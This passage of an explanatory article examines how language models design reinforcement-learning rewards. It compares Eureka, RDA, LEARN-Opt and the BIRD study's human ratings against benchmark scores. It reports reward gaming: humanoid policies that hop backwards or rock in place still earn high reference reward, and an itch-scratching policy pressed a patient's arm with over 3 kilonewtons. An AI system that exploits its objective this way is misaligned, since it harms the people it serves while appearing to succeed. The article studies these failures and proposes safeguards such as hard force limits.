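Ma, Subramanian and colleagues also checked how varied the rewards were. When they adjusted the weights of each generated reward to match their best one as closely as possible, the correlation between the two rose to nearly 1, which means the model kept writing almost the same terms with different weights. The same adjustment brought the rewards closer to GT Sophy's human-written reward, but they remained clearly different from it. Starting the search from GT Sophy's reward would therefore have added something new, though the researchers didn't try that. Whether it would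 have helped is less clear, because rewards that resembled it more closely did hardly any better.

### Replacing the human metric

Other methods need no human input after the task description. *RDA* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text. It splits an instruction, such as walking to a package and pushing it with both hands, into subtasks and writes a reward component for each. The model then rates images of each trained policy against the subtasks and uses the ratings to revise the reward. A numerical success rate might not reflect whether the policy used both hands as instructed, but a model that sees images of the policy can take this into account.

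*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system that also devises its own measures of success. It works from a plain-language description, without the simulator's source code, and uses language models to judge the candidates. The paper reports that LEARN-Opt found better policies than Eureka and worked with cheap language models.

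Having a model derive a metric from a task description could help with new tasks that don't have a good metric yet. But the metric can only be as complete as the description and the model's guesses about the rest. If the task is to make a humanoid run as fast as possible, the obvious metric is speed, and a squat jump could score well on it.

A search guided by a model judge can still score well on existing benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found in its tests that ERA-U, which relies on a vision-language model and never sees the benchmark score, ranked above every published method except REvolve. RDA was less consistent on tasks where success is hard to see, such as bathing a patient, than on simple ones such as pressing a button.

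The same researchers found that the model judge was least accurate on high-scoring policies, where its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human ratings differed by about 0.23 at every score level. A search that uses this judge may therefore stop improving once most of its policies are good. However, the comparison assumes that the benchmark score is right, so a judge that gave a low rating to a high-scoring policy with bad behaviour would count as inaccurate.

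### When people and scores disagree

Two members of the BIRD team rated 257 clips of trained policies to find out how well benchmark scores reflect what people want. Without knowing which method had produced each clip, they rated how fully the policy completed its task and, except on MuJoCo, how natural its behaviour looked. The table shows the rank correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark scores, and the average of each on a scale from 0 to 1.

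| Benchmark | Correlation | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The low correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench have different causes. On Assistax, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark. The robot arm often reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the video didn't show whether the tool was touching the right place. The benchmark could measure contact, so it probably measured completion more accurately than the raters did. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark gave high scores for movement that the raters didn't regard as walking or crawling.

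Two raters from the same team are a small sample, and the 95 per cent interval for Assistax runs from 0.00 to 0.76. The raters agreed fairly well about completion, with a correlation of 0.83 on the 24 clips both rated, but less about naturalness, at 0.54 on 17 clips. On HumanoidBench, though, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters gave all 73 with high confidence.

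Nine of the 67 learned HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Reinforcement learning often finds strange solutions, so the training might have been at fault rather than the reward. To check, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies.

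The form of the reference reward helps explain this. For walking, it multiplies terms for an upright posture, a speed close to one metre per second and low effort, but it has no term for how the legs move or which way the body faces.

In another case, a policy for scratching a patient's itch earned at least 75 per cent of the Assistax reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, so including the right variable in a reward does not guarantee a safe policy. The policy scored poorly on a second Assistax reward, which is meant to reflect human preferences.

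### Starting a search from a flawed reward

None of the BIRD searches started from these reference rewards, so we can only infer what effect that would have. It probably depends on which fitness function the search uses.

If a search started from the HumanoidBench walking reward and people judged the trained policies, they would see the hopping, and the model could add a term for alternating steps. Correcting the flawed starting reward would then take a round or two, much as it did for GPT-4's own first reward in Eureka's experiment with human comments.

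If the walking reward is also the fitness function, nothing in the search favors correcting the flaw. Suppose the starting reward trains a policy that hops backwards and scores 0.80, and a revision trains one that walks normally but scores 0.75. The search would keep the hopping policy's reward if both were in the same batch. Training more candidates could make the problem worse, because each one is another chance to find a strange movement that scores well. A search from scratch with this fitness function has the same weakness, and all nine high-scoring policies came from searches without a human-written starting reward.

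A good human reward could give some protection against a flawed score. If the first reward includes a term for alternating steps, the first policy may walk normally, and the search continues from a revision only if it scores higher than its competitors. The term would survive as long as removing it didn't raise the score. But this protection is weak, because a language model can delete or weaken a term by accident, as GPT-4 did with the penalty for a low torso and, on CatchUnderarm, with the human-written orientation term.

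A firm requirement is therefore safer in the fitness function than in the starting reward. For the itch task, the search could reject any policy that exceeds a maximum force, however well it scores. A person who knows about such limits can then help protect the patient without writing a reward.

### Should people and models design rewards together?

The best argument for designing rewards jointly is that people know what they want even when they can't put it into a formula. The students recognised a better run when they saw it, and four rounds of comments on a racing policy greatly improved its sportsmanship. In both cases the person provided information that was in neither the instruction nor the environment's code. A starting reward can also include such information, but its author has to anticipate problems, while someone commenting on a trained policy can respond to the problems that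 occur.

People can also check a reward written as code for mistakes before a policy causes harm. Ma and colleagues print Eureka's reward for PushBlock, a task in which two hands push two blocks to separate goals, and describe it as clean and interpretable compared with the messy human one. Because the code is short and well labelled, an error in it is easy to find. It has a term for each goal, but both terms measure the distance from the same object, so nothing encourages moving the second block to its goal. The human code contains leftover formulas but pairs each block with the correct goal.

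Ma and colleagues don't mention the error, so readable code doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice it. Muslimani and colleagues also found that practitioners who read two reward functions often picked the worse one. But checking whether a reward function has a separate term for each part of the task is easier than predicting how well it will work in training.

A human reward is also useful as a standard of comparison. In the Gran Turismo experiments, the researchers never gave GT Sophy's reward to the language model, but they took limits for collisions and time off the track from GT Sophy and used them to recognise unacceptable policies. Such a standard carries over the faults of the policy that sets it. Any habit that GT Sophy's designers had failed to correct would count as acceptable, as long as it didn't involve collisions or leaving the track.

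A search can build on people's errors as easily as on errors in a score. The Assistax raters couldn't see contact forces, so a search that relied on their ratings might have favoured policies that only appeared to help the patient. Raters might do better if they saw the measured forces next to the video. Rechecking only low-confidence ratings would not be enough, because in the BIRD study those ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as medium-confidence ratings were.

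Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raised a more general objection in a 2019 essay. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* summarises his argument as saying that general methods that scale with computing power tend to outperform methods built around human intuition in the long run. The paper draws two parallels in reward design, where automated search can produce better rewards than people write, and a simple search over design choices produced ERA-U and ERA-S.

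If this continues, the advantage of starting from a human-written reward should shrink as searches become cheaper and models improve. This may already have happened on Kettle.

Sutton's argument is about how to reach a goal, whereas people's comments and judgements mainly help to define it. ERA-U and ERA-S had the best benchmark scores, yet neither consistently achieved both success and natural behaviour on Assistax and HumanoidBench. The researchers expect stronger models to widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless natural behaviour becomes part of the objective or the feedback. They haven't tested this prediction, because they didn't systematically vary the model that wrote the rewards.

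The search that produced ERA-U also relied on human judgement. The researchers tried 24 configurations in four stages, and after each stage they chose which configuration to build on, because the results were too close for a fixed rule. By watching the clips, they also discovered that their model judge had been scoring clips in which the camera didn't show the outcome. More computing power would only have produced more scores from the same clips. The researchers recorded them again from a better angle.
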